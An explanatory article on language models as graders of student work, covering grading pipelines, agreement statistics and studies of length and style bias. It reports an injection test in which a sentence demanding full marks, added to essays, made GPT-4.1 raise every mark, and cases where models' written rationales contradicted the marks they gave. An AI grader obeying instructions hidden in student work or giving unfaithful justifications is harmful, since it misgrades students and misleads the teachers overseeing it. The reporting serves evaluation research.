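# Language models as graders of student work: is the reasoning behind the mark checked?

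## How a language model marks student work

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text before it. It produces text by picking one word after another, and it can mark an exam answer this way when given the answer and the written rules for awarding marks. These rules are called the mark scheme, or rubric, and each point in them that can earn credit separately is a criterion.

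Computers marked essays long before language models could. The older engines measure features such as grammar errors or sentence variety and combine them using statistical weights. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson (2026) explains that experts can fully interpret how such an engine reached a mark, and that its designers control which features count. Williamson adds that nobody can fully interpret how a language model reached a mark, and that researchers have to find out whether its marks depend on relevant features. Language models are attractive because one general model may be able to mark many different tasks, with no need to build an engine for each.

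Language models mark student work in settings ranging from individual teachers using a chatbot to government trials. For a 2025 report on how educators use its chatbot Claude, the AI company Anthropic sorted about 74,000 conversations from accounts with university email addresses. Some 7% concerned assessing students, and in 48.9% of the grading-related conversations the user largely handed the task over to Claude. The academics Anthropic surveyed nevertheless thought grading was what AI did worst, and Anthropic could not tell how many of the outputs were used in real grades. Singapore's education ministry gives geography teachers a tool, Markly, which a teacher sets up with three to five hand-marked scripts. It can award grades, but *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes a teacher in the English pilot who uses it only for feedback. British universities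 are still debating whether a model should mark first and an academic sign off the result, according to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026). Ofqual does not accept AI as the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates, and under *Using AI with confidence*, a guide from the awarding body City & Guilds, assessors remain accountable for marks they reach with AI help. No More Marking, which has worked with more than 2,000 schools in England and Wales, has human and AI judges compare pairs of scripts and decide which is better, without a mark scheme. Less is public about American state tests. A parent who looked into Arkansas's essay scoring for the blog post *I ran over 1,000 API calls* found a 2020–2021 document describing a feature-based engine, but nothing on whether the scoring now uses a language model.

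### What goes in and what comes out

At its simplest, a language model marks work using only the question, the mark scheme and the student's answer. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) used these three inputs in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*. They work for Medly AI, a company that sells AI marking, and they tested models on 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs (the exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16). The whole instruction was "Mark the student's answer using the mark scheme provided." They attached an image of any handwritten answer. The model had to reply with a single whole number in JSON, a text format that other software can read. Many current models can write out long reasoning before they answer, but Fox and colleagues switched this off in every model except one, whose lowest setting was "low". At list prices, marking 1,000 papers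 this way cost between $1 and $120.

One maths question asks for the highest common factor of 84 and 126. The mark scheme gives one mark for a correct method, such as breaking either number into primes, and one for the answer, 42. A student drew factor trees and circled 42. Two examiners each gave 2 out of 2, and so did the model. The model output only the number 2, so a reader cannot tell whether the factor trees affected the mark.

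Other designers include more in the prompt. The prompt in *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), written for school economics, adds extracts from the syllabus, descriptions of performance bands and marked examples. The grader in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) receives a sample solution and a warning in capitals that the student's answer does not have to match it. The warning is justified because a correct proof can look nothing like the sample.

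A reference solution can also mislead a model. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had models mark physics answers without a reference solution, with the official one, and with a deliberately false one. The official solution brought the models' marks closer to human marks, while the false one moved them further away. The researchers interpreted this as models deferring to whatever reference they were given. The answers came from an older language model, not students, so the result is more about how models treat a reference than how well they would mark in a classroom.

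*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models as evaluators, distinguishes three kinds of output: the result, an explanation of the result, and feedback on how to improve. In marking, the result is the mark, and the explanation is the text a grader writes to explain it. The following sections call this text the justification. Fox and colleagues asked for only a mark. The economics prompt asks for a mark, the learning outcomes that the question tests, and a short justification.

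The order of these parts matters because a language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it. The economics prompt lists the mark first and the justification last. If the model writes them in that order, the justification cannot have shaped the mark, because the mark was written first. Reasons written before the mark can shape it, but the mark may still not follow from them.

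Some designs deliberately leave out the reasons. The German prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tells the model to read the answer, gather evidence for each criterion, apply the criterion's definition strictly, and then check that no criterion is missing. The model is told to do all this "internally" and output only the final JSON. The teacher gets a value for every criterion but none of the evidence, and so cannot tell whether the model followed the procedure.

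### End-to-end graders and pipelines

An end-to-end grader produces a mark from the question, mark scheme and student's answer, with no check on the steps between. Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *AutoSCORE*, write it as a single function, ŷ = f(X, R), where X is the question with its mark scheme and any reference material, R is the student's response, and ŷ is the predicted mark. They object that such a grader can reach the same mark as a human by a different process that nobody can trace. Because no step checks the criteria one by one, the grader may also overlook some, overweight others, and apply different standards to similar answers.

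Wang and colleagues instead split marking into two model calls. The first extracts from the response whatever bears on the mark scheme and stores it in a structured record, Z = f_extract(X, R). The second assigns the mark using that record together with the response and the mark scheme, ŷ = f_scoring(Z, X, R). Their example is a science question about stretching plastics, worth three marks for a valid conclusion and two improvements to the experiment. The student concludes that plastic B stretched most and suggests stating what kind of plastic it was and how much weight hung on each clamp. The record lists the conclusion and only the suggestion about weight, and the mark is 2. An examiner might or might not accept the other suggestion, but a teacher who reads the record can see that it was left out, which the mark alone would not show, and can dispute the mark on that basis.

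The second call still sees the whole response, and so it can depart from the record. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, close that gap by taking the arithmetic away from the model. For each criterion the model returns true or false, plus a justification for the examiner and feedback for the student. Ordinary software then adds up the points:

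S = w₁·[criterion 1 met] + w₂·[criterion 2 met] + … + wₖ·[criterion k met]

Each w is the number of points the criterion carries, and each bracket is 1 if the model returned true and 0 if it returned false. In Schaus and Ronval's example, a trigonometric equation worth 8 points, the five criteria carry 2, 2, 1.5, 2 and 0.5 points. The sample answer takes only the positive square root, so the model returns false for the fourth criterion and the total is 6. Schaus and Ronval ran the method on 1,752 handwritten scripts from a Belgian engineering entrance exam that human instructors had already marked.

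Here the total always matches the decisions on the individual criteria. Those decisions can still be wrong, and they all come from one call to the model. Because the mark is split by criterion, an examiner can dispute the fourth criterion without having to dispute the overall mark of 6.

A system can use several models without being a pipeline in this sense. In the study of proof-based courses, two copies of a model each graded the answer, and a third compared the finished grades and feedback and picked the better of the two. Each grader had instructions to choose one item from every category of the mark scheme and add up the points, but it did all of this itself, in one go.

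### Three meanings of "reasoning"

People who discuss AI marking use the word "reasoning" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The student's reasoning is the working on the page, such as factor trees, lines of algebra or the argument of an essay. Mark schemes often reward it separately from the answer.

The grader's written reasoning is text the model produces about the student's work, either before the mark, as notes on each criterion, or after it, as a justification. People tend to take this text for an account of how the model decided the mark, because it reads like one an examiner would write.

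The computation behind the mark is the very large number of arithmetic operations the model performs to turn the input into a probability for each possible mark. Williamson calls these models black boxes because even their designers cannot readily explain why a given input led to a given output, and warns that the available techniques for explaining them can mislead.

*EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project with the exam board AQA, measures how a model's likely mark changes as it writes out its reasoning. It cuts off the reasoning after each step, adds the closing words that normally introduce the mark, and records the probability the model gives each possible mark at that point. This shows whether a step moved the likely mark towards or away from the human one, but not why.

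A language model can fail as a grader in two ways. It may not check the student's working, and instead base the mark on something else, such as whether the final answer is right. It may also give an unfaithful justification, meaning that the stated reasons are not the ones that produced the mark, however sensible they sound. A grader can have either fault without the other. For example, if it looks only at the final answer and gives that as its reason, it has not checked the working, but its justification is faithful.

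### An example: simplifying 16/64

In a three-mark question, students have to simplify 16/64 and show their working. The mark scheme gives one mark for finding the common factor (16), one for dividing the top and bottom by it, and one for the answer (1/4). A student can earn the answer mark without the other two.

One student strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, and writes 1/4.

Striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, but the method is invalid. The 6 in 16 stands for six units and the 6 in 64 for six tens, so striking them out does not divide anything. The same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, but 26/64 equals 13/32. An examiner who follows the mark scheme therefore gives one mark for the answer and none for the factor or the division. The gold mark, which is the human mark that serves as the standard for the grader, is 1 out of 3.

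Now suppose three graders mark the script.

| Criterion | Gold mark | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the common factor 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Divides top and bottom by it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 1/4 (independent) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Grader A writes that the student has correctly simplified the fraction and gives full marks, but it has based the mark on the right answer without checking the working.

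Grader B writes that striking out digits is not division and that the student found no common factor, but that the correct answer earns its own mark.

Grader C writes that the student spotted the common factor 6, failed to divide by it, and cannot have the answer mark because the method was invalid. This reasoning contains two mistakes, since 6 is not a factor of either 16 or 64 and the answer mark does not depend on the method. The mistakes happen to offset each other, so the total mark is still correct. They would not do so on a script that turns 26/64 into 2/4, because grader C would again credit the "common factor" and the gold mark would be 0.

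A grader that returns only a number shows only the bottom row of the table, where B and C are identical. They also count as identical in any statistic computed from total marks, including quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure of agreement between markers.

Grader B's justification fits the mark scheme, but the mark might still have come from a shortcut, a feature that tends to go with good answers but that the mark scheme doesn't reward. For example, the model may give about 1 out of 3 to any script this short. One way to test this is to change the student's answer from 1/4 to 1/3 and leave everything else the same. This removes the only reason grader B gave for awarding a mark, so the mark should fall to 0. If it stays at 1, something other than the correct answer was producing it.

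### Outcome and process supervision

The difference between graders B and C also matters when developers train a grader. Outcome supervision trains a model only on whether its final result is right, which for a grader means how close its mark is to the gold mark. Graders B and C would therefore earn the same reward for the 16/64 script.

Process supervision trains a model on the quality of its intermediate steps. A person or another model judges each step, so grader C would lose credit for the line that calls 6 a common factor, even though its total is right.

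Both terms come from work on models that solve maths problems, where the model is in the role of the student. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) counted separately how often a model got the final answer wrong and how often it got the answer right with at least one faulty step. A program that checks only final answers would give full credit to the student who struck out the sixes. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that such a program will pass solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

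## What agreement with human marks can and cannot show

Researchers usually test a grader by giving it scripts that people have already marked and measuring how closely the two sets of marks agree.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is mean absolute error (MAE). It is the average gap between the grader's mark g and the gold mark h over n scripts:

MAE = (|g₁ − h₁| + |g₂ − h₂| + … + |gₙ − hₙ|) / n

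MAE is easy to interpret because it is measured in marks, but it doesn't correct for chance agreement. If nearly every student earns 2 out of 3, a grader that gives everyone 2 will have a very small error.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for chance and penalises large gaps more. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives the usual formula:

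QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of scripts that got mark i from the human and mark j from the grader. Eᵢⱼ is the share that would get that pair of marks if the grader's marks were randomly shuffled among the scripts. N is the number of possible marks. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values above 0.70 are commonly called substantial, and values above 0.80 strong.

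Suppose six students answer a question worth up to four marks, and two graders mark their scripts.

| | Marks for the six scripts | MAE | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold marks | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | | | |
| Grader D | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Grader E | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Grader D is one mark out on two of the six scripts, so its average squared gap is 2/6 = 0.333. Chance agreement comes from pairing every gold mark with every one of D's marks, which gives 36 pairs with an average squared gap of 42/36 = 1.167. The (N − 1)² cancels from the numerator and denominator, so QWK is 1 − 0.333/1.167 = 0.71, which counts as substantial even though D mismarked the best and worst scripts.

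Rank correlation (Spearman's, in the table) measures only whether the grader puts the scripts in the same order as the human. Grader E gives every script one mark too many, but its order is perfect, so a teacher could correct its marks by subtracting one. Subtracting a fixed number would not correct D's marks, because D gave the same mark to a script worth 0 and two scripts worth 1.

Uto shows in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) that QWK is close to the ordinary correlation between the two sets of marks, multiplied by a penalty for differences in their average and spread. For D this is 0.87 × 0.82, with the penalty due entirely to its marks being bunched in the middle. For E it is 1 × 0.65, with the penalty due entirely to its marks being too high. QWK alone does not distinguish these faults. It also depends on how the marks are distributed, which is one reason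 *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of essay scoring, reports a rank correlation alongside it.

### Same marks, different reasons

These statistics use only the marks, so they cannot distinguish graders that, like B and C, give the same marks for different reasons. A larger sample helps only if it includes scripts on which those reasons would lead to different marks.

Suppose 200 students answer the 16/64 question. Of these, 120 simplify the fraction properly and earn 3 marks, 70 make no progress and earn 0, and 10 reach 1/4 by striking out the sixes and earn 1. A grader that looks only for the answer 1/4 gives 3 marks to 130 students and 0 to the other 70. It gives ten scripts 2 marks too many, but its MAE is only 0.1 and its QWK is 0.95, although it has not read any of the working.

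Suppose students discover that the grader ignores working, and next year half of the 130 who reach 1/4 do it by striking out the sixes. The grader has not changed, but its QWK falls to 0.68. The earlier figure depended on the students being marked as well as on the grader.

A grader's reasons may matter little if it marks the same question for similar students and only the mark is used. They matter more when the question is new, because a shortcut that used to work may fail. Deferring to the reference solution, for example, failed when Yeadon and colleagues supplied a false one. Reasons also matter for unusual answers, which may be so rare in a sample that marking them all wrongly barely changes the agreement statistic. And they matter whenever students act on feedback, because a student who believes grader C will think that 6 is a factor of 16.

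*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of 890 QWK values for short answers written by children, treats agreement with human raters as a measure of accuracy as well as reliability. This is reasonable for the marks themselves if the human marks are sound, but agreement does not show how the grader reached its marks.

### The case for trusting the marks

Agreement with human marks is still evidence about a model's reasoning, because the more varied the scripts are, the harder it is for a crude shortcut to reproduce the marks on all of them. National exams are a good test because their scripts vary widely, and the largest recent test of this kind comes from Estonia.

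*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used essays from national trial exams held in spring 2024, 781 from year 9 and 764 from year 12. Two assessors had marked each essay. The official mark scheme has nine criteria, from argumentation to punctuation, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 27. The models had no training on marked Estonian essays. They received the essay, the task and the description of one criterion at a time, and wrote out their reasons before giving each mark. This is more structured than asking for a single mark for the whole essay, but the study did not check how the models reached each mark.

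| Year and model | Average difference from human mark | MAE (out of 27) | Totals within human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| Year 9, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| Year 9, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| Year 9, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| Year 9, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| Year 12, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| Year 12, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
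| Year 12, GPT-4.1 with a harsher prompt | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

In year 9, the best models' marks differed from the human marks by about a tenth of the scale, in a language with some 900,000 native speakers. On some criteria, such as vocabulary, the models came close to human performance because the assessors themselves differed so much. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

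In Karjus and colleagues' own results, however, between 36% and 68% of totals fell within the human range, so their conclusion that the models always stayed within it goes too far. The range is also generous, because its lower end is the sum of the lower human mark on each criterion and its upper end is the sum of the higher. If one assessor gives 3 and 0 on two criteria and the other gives 0 and 3, both award a total of 3, but the range runs from 0 to 6.

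They also took 100 year 9 essays and added to each a sentence ordering the grader to award full marks, which no student in the sample seems to have tried. GPT-4.1 raised its mark for every essay, by 6.43 points on average and by as much as 16. Its MAE of 2.94 was measured on the ordinary essays, so it did not reflect this weakness.

Results on other tasks vary widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 65 studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) reports values between −0.04 and 0.02 on university students' essays. Good agreement with human marks on one exam is therefore weak evidence of good agreement on another.

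### Totals that agree and criteria that don't

An overall mark can also look right because errors on separate criteria cancel out. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university on seven criteria. Some prompts contained only the marking criteria, and others also included human marks, with or without the examiner's feedback.

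The average human mark was 66.1 out of 100, and the models' averages ranged from 3.6 marks below that to 7.3 above. On single criteria, the averages differed by up to 16.1 marks. GPT-4o, given only the marking criteria and one essay at a time, came within 1.2 marks of the human average overall, but was 8 marks below it on presentation. Its higher marks on other criteria offset that gap.

The models also made large errors on individual essays, which the averages don't show. Overall marks were up to 24 too low or 21 too high, and one essay's mark for organisation was 40 too high. (Cardiff University's press release, *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), describes the 40 as a gap "at the individual essay level", which readers could mistake for a gap in the overall mark.) Like grader D, the models bunched their marks in the middle. For each extra mark from the human,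 the model's mark rose by only 0.038. A model would give about 66 to an essay the examiner gave 50, and about 67 to one the examiner gave 80. A team led by the University of Cambridge (2026) also found that models undervalued the best psychology essays and overvalued the worst.

Only one examiner marked each of the 50 essays, and Kay and colleagues acknowledge that such marks may be unreliable. Random errors in the human marks would flatten the slope, but they could bring it from 1 down to 0.038 on their own only if nearly all the variation in the examiners' marks was error. The study shows that these two versions of ChatGPT could not replace the examiners, but it is too narrow to support the claim in the press release's title that generative AI cannot mark essays.

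### One prompt, one exam

Models have done much better on computer science exams. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested graders on a computer vision exam that 570 students took and two people marked. The best set-up, Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral prompt, had an MAE of 1.64 out of 35 against the average of the two human marks. The two humans differed by 2.61.

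The researchers then added a short preamble of the kind an instructor might write. In it they called the model a harsh teaching assistant, told it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." They tried this on 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With the neutral prompt, the models' MAE ranged from 2.85 to 7.49. With the preamble, it rose to 8 or more for 14 of them, and three gave almost every student 0. A model's error with the neutral prompt did not predict whether it would under-grade this severely. The leading closed models did better, although GPT-5.5's error still rose from 2.43 to 4.43.

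The researchers read the rationales by hand in two of the collapsed runs. In one run, 20% of the submissions marked 0 had a rationale that listed partial credit, and in the other, 43% did. In these cases the model applied the mark scheme when writing the rationale but followed the preamble when giving the mark.

On a second exam, taken by 1,038 students in machine learning, the same preamble made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better. The seven had been too generous, and the added harshness happened to cancel that out. MAE does not show the direction of such errors. A model's accuracy on one exam also did not predict its accuracy on the other (the rank correlation was −0.07). Habibullah and colleagues recommend testing several prompts on the exam to be graded, and reporting whether a grader is too harsh or too generous alongside its MAE.

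Repeating the marking or adding more models doesn't settle the matter either. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models each mark 996 short science answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection, three times. The models scored every answer on five qualities, such as whether it covered the right concepts and related them correctly. The averaged scores were very stable, with an intraclass correlation of at least 0.977, a statistic that is close to 1 when differences between answers far outweigh differences between runs. But two runs of the GPT model gave exactly the same score to only 36% of answers, though the differences were usually small.

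The scores also helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, the models scored the correct answer higher 87% to 91% of the time, compared with 76% for a formula based on length and shared words and 59% for length alone. When Zhao and Li turned the scores into right-or-wrong verdicts, the three models disagreed with the official labels on 154, 159 and 169 answers. All three disagreed with the labels on the same 89 answers, whereas about four would be expected if their disagreements were independent. Agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right, whether this overlap comes from weaknesses they have in common or from errors in the official labels. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no fresh human marks.

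### When human markers disagree

Gold marks contain errors too, which limits what any comparison with them can prove. Uto treats each human mark as the essay's true mark plus a random error. The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in the gold marks that comes from real differences between essays. A grader that always gave the true mark would still reach a QWK of only about √ρ because of the errors in the gold marks.

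Uto estimated this ceiling for two public collections of essays, using the average or sum of two raters' marks as the gold mark. For ASAP, which contains English essays on eight topics, the ceiling averaged 0.93, and agreement between the two raters was 0.75. For ELLIPSE, which contains essays by people learning English, the ceiling was 0.82, and agreement between the raters was only 0.50. A grader that scores 0.65 on ELLIPSE therefore agrees with the gold marks better than the raters agree with each other, but is still well short of perfect.

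A grader can appear to beat the agreement between two examiners while being no better than one of them, because it is compared with the average of their marks, and averaging cancels some of their errors. If the grader's errors are as large as one examiner's, and all the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, its MAE against the average will be about 13% smaller than the MAE between the two examiners. On the computer vision exam, this would mean 2.26 instead of 2.61.

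Habibullah and colleagues therefore also compared each grader with the two examiners separately. GPT-5.5 with a lenient prompt had an MAE of 2.25, and on this fairer test it was indistinguishable from another human examiner. Gemini 3 Flash differed from each examiner by about half a mark less than the examiners differed from each other. The researchers call such a grader more reliable rather than more correct, because they had no standard other than the examiners' marks.

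This reasoning assumes that examiners' errors are independent. If both examiners favour long essays, averaging their marks does not remove that preference. Uto points out that shared bias can lower the actual maximum agreement a perfect grader could reach. A grader with the same bias, however, would agree with the examiners more closely than its accuracy justified.

### Is human marking any different?

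A defender of end-to-end graders can reply that we accept human marking on the same kind of evidence. We cannot observe an examiner's reasoning directly, and exam authorities check examiners largely by comparing marks. In Estonia's final year 12 exam, two people mark each essay, and a third steps in if their marks differ by more than 30%. According to Karjus and colleagues, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker in 2024, and 60% of that year's 96 appeals led to a higher mark. When two examiners agree, this check does not show whether they agreed for the same reasons.

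If a language model agrees with examiners as well as another examiner would, on the same exam and with similar students, there is about as much reason to accept its marks in that setting as the other examiner's. It would be odd to reject them only because nobody can see the reasons behind them.

Agreement is only one reason we trust examiners. They have also learned the subject, they can answer questions about a mark, and we know a good deal about how people go wrong. An examiner who marks one exam sensibly is unlikely to add six points because an essay contains a demand for full marks, or to give a whole class 0 because of one sentence in the instructions. Language models whose marks agreed fairly well with human marks did both. The same QWK therefore supports a narrower conclusion about a model than about a person.

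If an examiner misunderstands a type of answer, the mistake affects one pile of scripts, and a second examiner may notice it. A model with the same misunderstanding may mark every script in the country, and the SciEntsBank results suggest that a second model will often miss the error too.

The reply does expose a weakness in human marking, since agreement cannot show an examiner's reasons either. Changing one thing in a script, as in the test proposed for grader B, is a more direct check of those reasons. Exam boards could run this test on examiners as well as on models.

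## When marks follow style and length instead of the criteria

Researchers can investigate what a model's marks depend on by measuring features of the scripts, such as length or vocabulary, and checking how closely the marks correlate with them. They can also change one feature of a script and have the model mark it again.

Length alone predicts human marks well. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) studied 1,000 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. The shortest fifth of the essays had an average human score of 1.88, and the longest fifth 4.07. They used 100 of the essays to match word counts to scores, then scored the rest by word count. Agreement with the human scores reached a QWK of 0.69, not far below the 0.745 between two human raters on this collection. The best of 18 open-weight language models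 reached 0.60 using the official mark scheme. The models had no marked essays to learn from, but using the same 100 essays to adjust the average of the best three still gave a QWK of only 0.62.

### How a shortcut arises

Suppose a mark scheme rewards a clear position backed by evidence. Pupils who can provide this also tend to write more, use a wider vocabulary and make fewer mistakes, so all of these features help predict the mark. If long, polished essays tend to be praised in a language model's training text, the model can predict a high mark from length and polish without checking whether the evidence supports the position. Developers can also cause this more directly, without intending to, by training a grader on marked scripts, which contain the same patterns.

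In science, a grading model may use keywords as a shortcut. Students who can explain why heating makes water molecules move faster will nearly always mention "molecules" and "energy", but so will some students who can't.

Grading by style or length becomes visible only on scripts where it produces a different mark from the one the criteria call for, such as a long essay that repeats itself, a short answer that gets everything right, or a sound argument in clumsy English. A typical sample contains few such scripts.

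On the American essays, the language models' scores followed length less closely than the human raters' scores did. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.73 for the human raters and 0.42 for the typical model, which gave the shortest fifth of the essays about half a point too much and the longest fifth 0.78 points too little. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar gap on essays from the same collection. But on ELLIPSE, the collection of learners' essays, it reports that the model's scores followed length somewhat more closely than the human raters' scores did.

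The human raters of the American essays may have rewarded length, or the longer essays may have been better in ways that the models missed. The correlations fit either explanation. When Rangel and Davalos added length to the average of the best three models, QWK rose to 0.76, slightly above the agreement between human raters. But a grader that uses length can agree more closely with human marks while marking on worse grounds. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for consequential decisions, because doing so partly copies the raters' reliance on it.

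### The OpRaise study

The largest recent test on real university work comes from OpRaise, a project led by the University of Cambridge. It published its first report, *AI in University Assessment*, in May 2026, and *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gave the full analysis in October. The project collected 761 psychology essays from 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. Staff had already marked the essays out of 100 as part of the students' degrees.

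The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the essays. They tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the essays, chose the most accurate prompt for each, and tested it on the other 608. They also combined the three models' marks into a weighted average, which they call the ensemble. British universities sort marks into bands. A first is 70 or more, a 2:1 is 60 to 69, a 2:2 is 50 to 59, and thirds and fails are below 50.

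| University | Essays tested | Ensemble gave the same band | Match if every essay got a 2:1 | MAE (out of 100) | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 63% | 53% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 53% | about 50% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 35% | 36% | 8.3 | 0.34 |

The fourth column is derived from the share of essays that examiners placed in the 2:1 band. At Manchester Metropolitan, giving every essay a 2:1 would have matched the examiners' bands about as often as the ensemble did. The ensemble could still partly distinguish better essays from worse ones, since its marks there had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the human marks.

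Corsi and colleagues calculated that the mix of grades explained only 12% of the gap in MAE between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Most of the gap arose because the models marked Manchester Metropolitan essays less accurately even within the same band. The University of Cambridge's news article about the project, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, suggests that accuracy differed between universities because their ranges of grades differed, with the narrowest at Cambridge, but Nottingham's marks had a narrower spread than Cambridge's.

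All three models bunched their marks towards the middle. When examiners' marks for two essays differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. On average, the ensemble marked essays below 50 too high by 11.6 marks and firsts too low by 11.9. Some prompts warned the models about this and told them to use the full scale, but the warning didn't make any of the models more accurate.

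If marks rest on weak evidence, we would expect them to bunch around the average, which is the safest guess for an essay of unknown quality. But bunching doesn't prove that the models used shortcuts, because a model could judge essays well and still avoid very high and very low marks.

### Why consistent marks can still be wrong

Three models each marked 165 essays five times. Each model's marks were very consistent, with intraclass correlations between 0.968 and 0.999. The models also agreed closely with one another, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91.

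Repeating the marking shows how much of a mark is due to chance, but it cannot show whether the rest comes from the essay's quality or its length. A program that marked essays by counting words would give the same essay the same mark every time, and two such programs would always agree.

As on the SciEntsBank answers, the models also tended to miss the gold marks together. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of essays, compared with the 18.8% that Corsi and colleagues calculated would occur if their errors were independent. The models agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate.

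A statistical tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), uses simulated marks for requests written in a second language to demonstrate the problem. The simulation included a reward for length. Five steps of analysis, including checks of reliability and agreement with human marks, failed to detect it. A sixth compared the gap between machine and human marks with response length. The machine mark rose by 0.23 points relative to the human mark for every extra 9.5 words. An exam board that already has both sets of marks could run this check at almost no cost.

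### What the OpRaise marks followed

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each essay, including word count, range of vocabulary, sentence length and spelling errors, and condensed them into six broader measures. These measures and the university together explained 38.5% of the variation in the ensemble's marks, which average the marks of several models, but only 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Averaging raises the ensemble's figure by removing some of the models' random variation, but the figure for each model alone was still at least 32%.

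Random error also lowers the figure for human marks, since no feature of an essay can explain it. The lowest correlation between two markers that Corsi and colleagues cite for compulsory psychology units is 0.47. If the human marks in this study were that unreliable, correcting for the error would raise their figure from 11.1% to about 24% (0.111 / 0.47). The models' marks would still have followed the measured features more closely.

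In the October analysis, human marks were related to language features, although OpRaise had described that relationship as broadly negligible in May. The measure that combined length with density of information was the strongest predictor of both human marks and the ensemble's, and richer vocabulary went with higher marks from both. The only clear difference was in sentence complexity, which went with higher marks from the models but had no detectable relationship with human marks. At Manchester Metropolitan, the ensemble's marks followed 29 of the 33 features more closely than human marks did, compared with 27 at Cambridge and only 14 at Nottingham.

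Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, so it does not show that style caused the marks, although the headline of the University of Cambridge article describes AI as "rewarding 'style over substance'". Students who write complex sentences may also make more complex arguments, so a model that rewarded only the arguments would appear to reward the sentences too. If the models do depend on style, the problem is likely to grow as students use better writing tools, because polished prose will be a weaker sign that a student understands the subject.

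### Changing the style and keeping the content

Researchers can isolate the effect of style on a mark by rewriting an answer without changing what it says. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 questions each in maths, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote every answer in three ways, with grammar errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked all four versions out of 10. The prompt included an instruction not to penalise grammar, writing style or informal language.

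| Change to the essays | Marks lost, Llama | Marks lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Marks for maths and programming barely changed. One informal maths answer included "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", but its solution was still easy to check. Style and content are harder to separate in an essay, where slang may make an argument less precise. Jadhav and colleagues wrote both the original and the altered essays and did not use independent examiners, so some of the lost marks may reflect weaker arguments. The large penalties are still worrying because the models were told to ignore style, although both models are now old.

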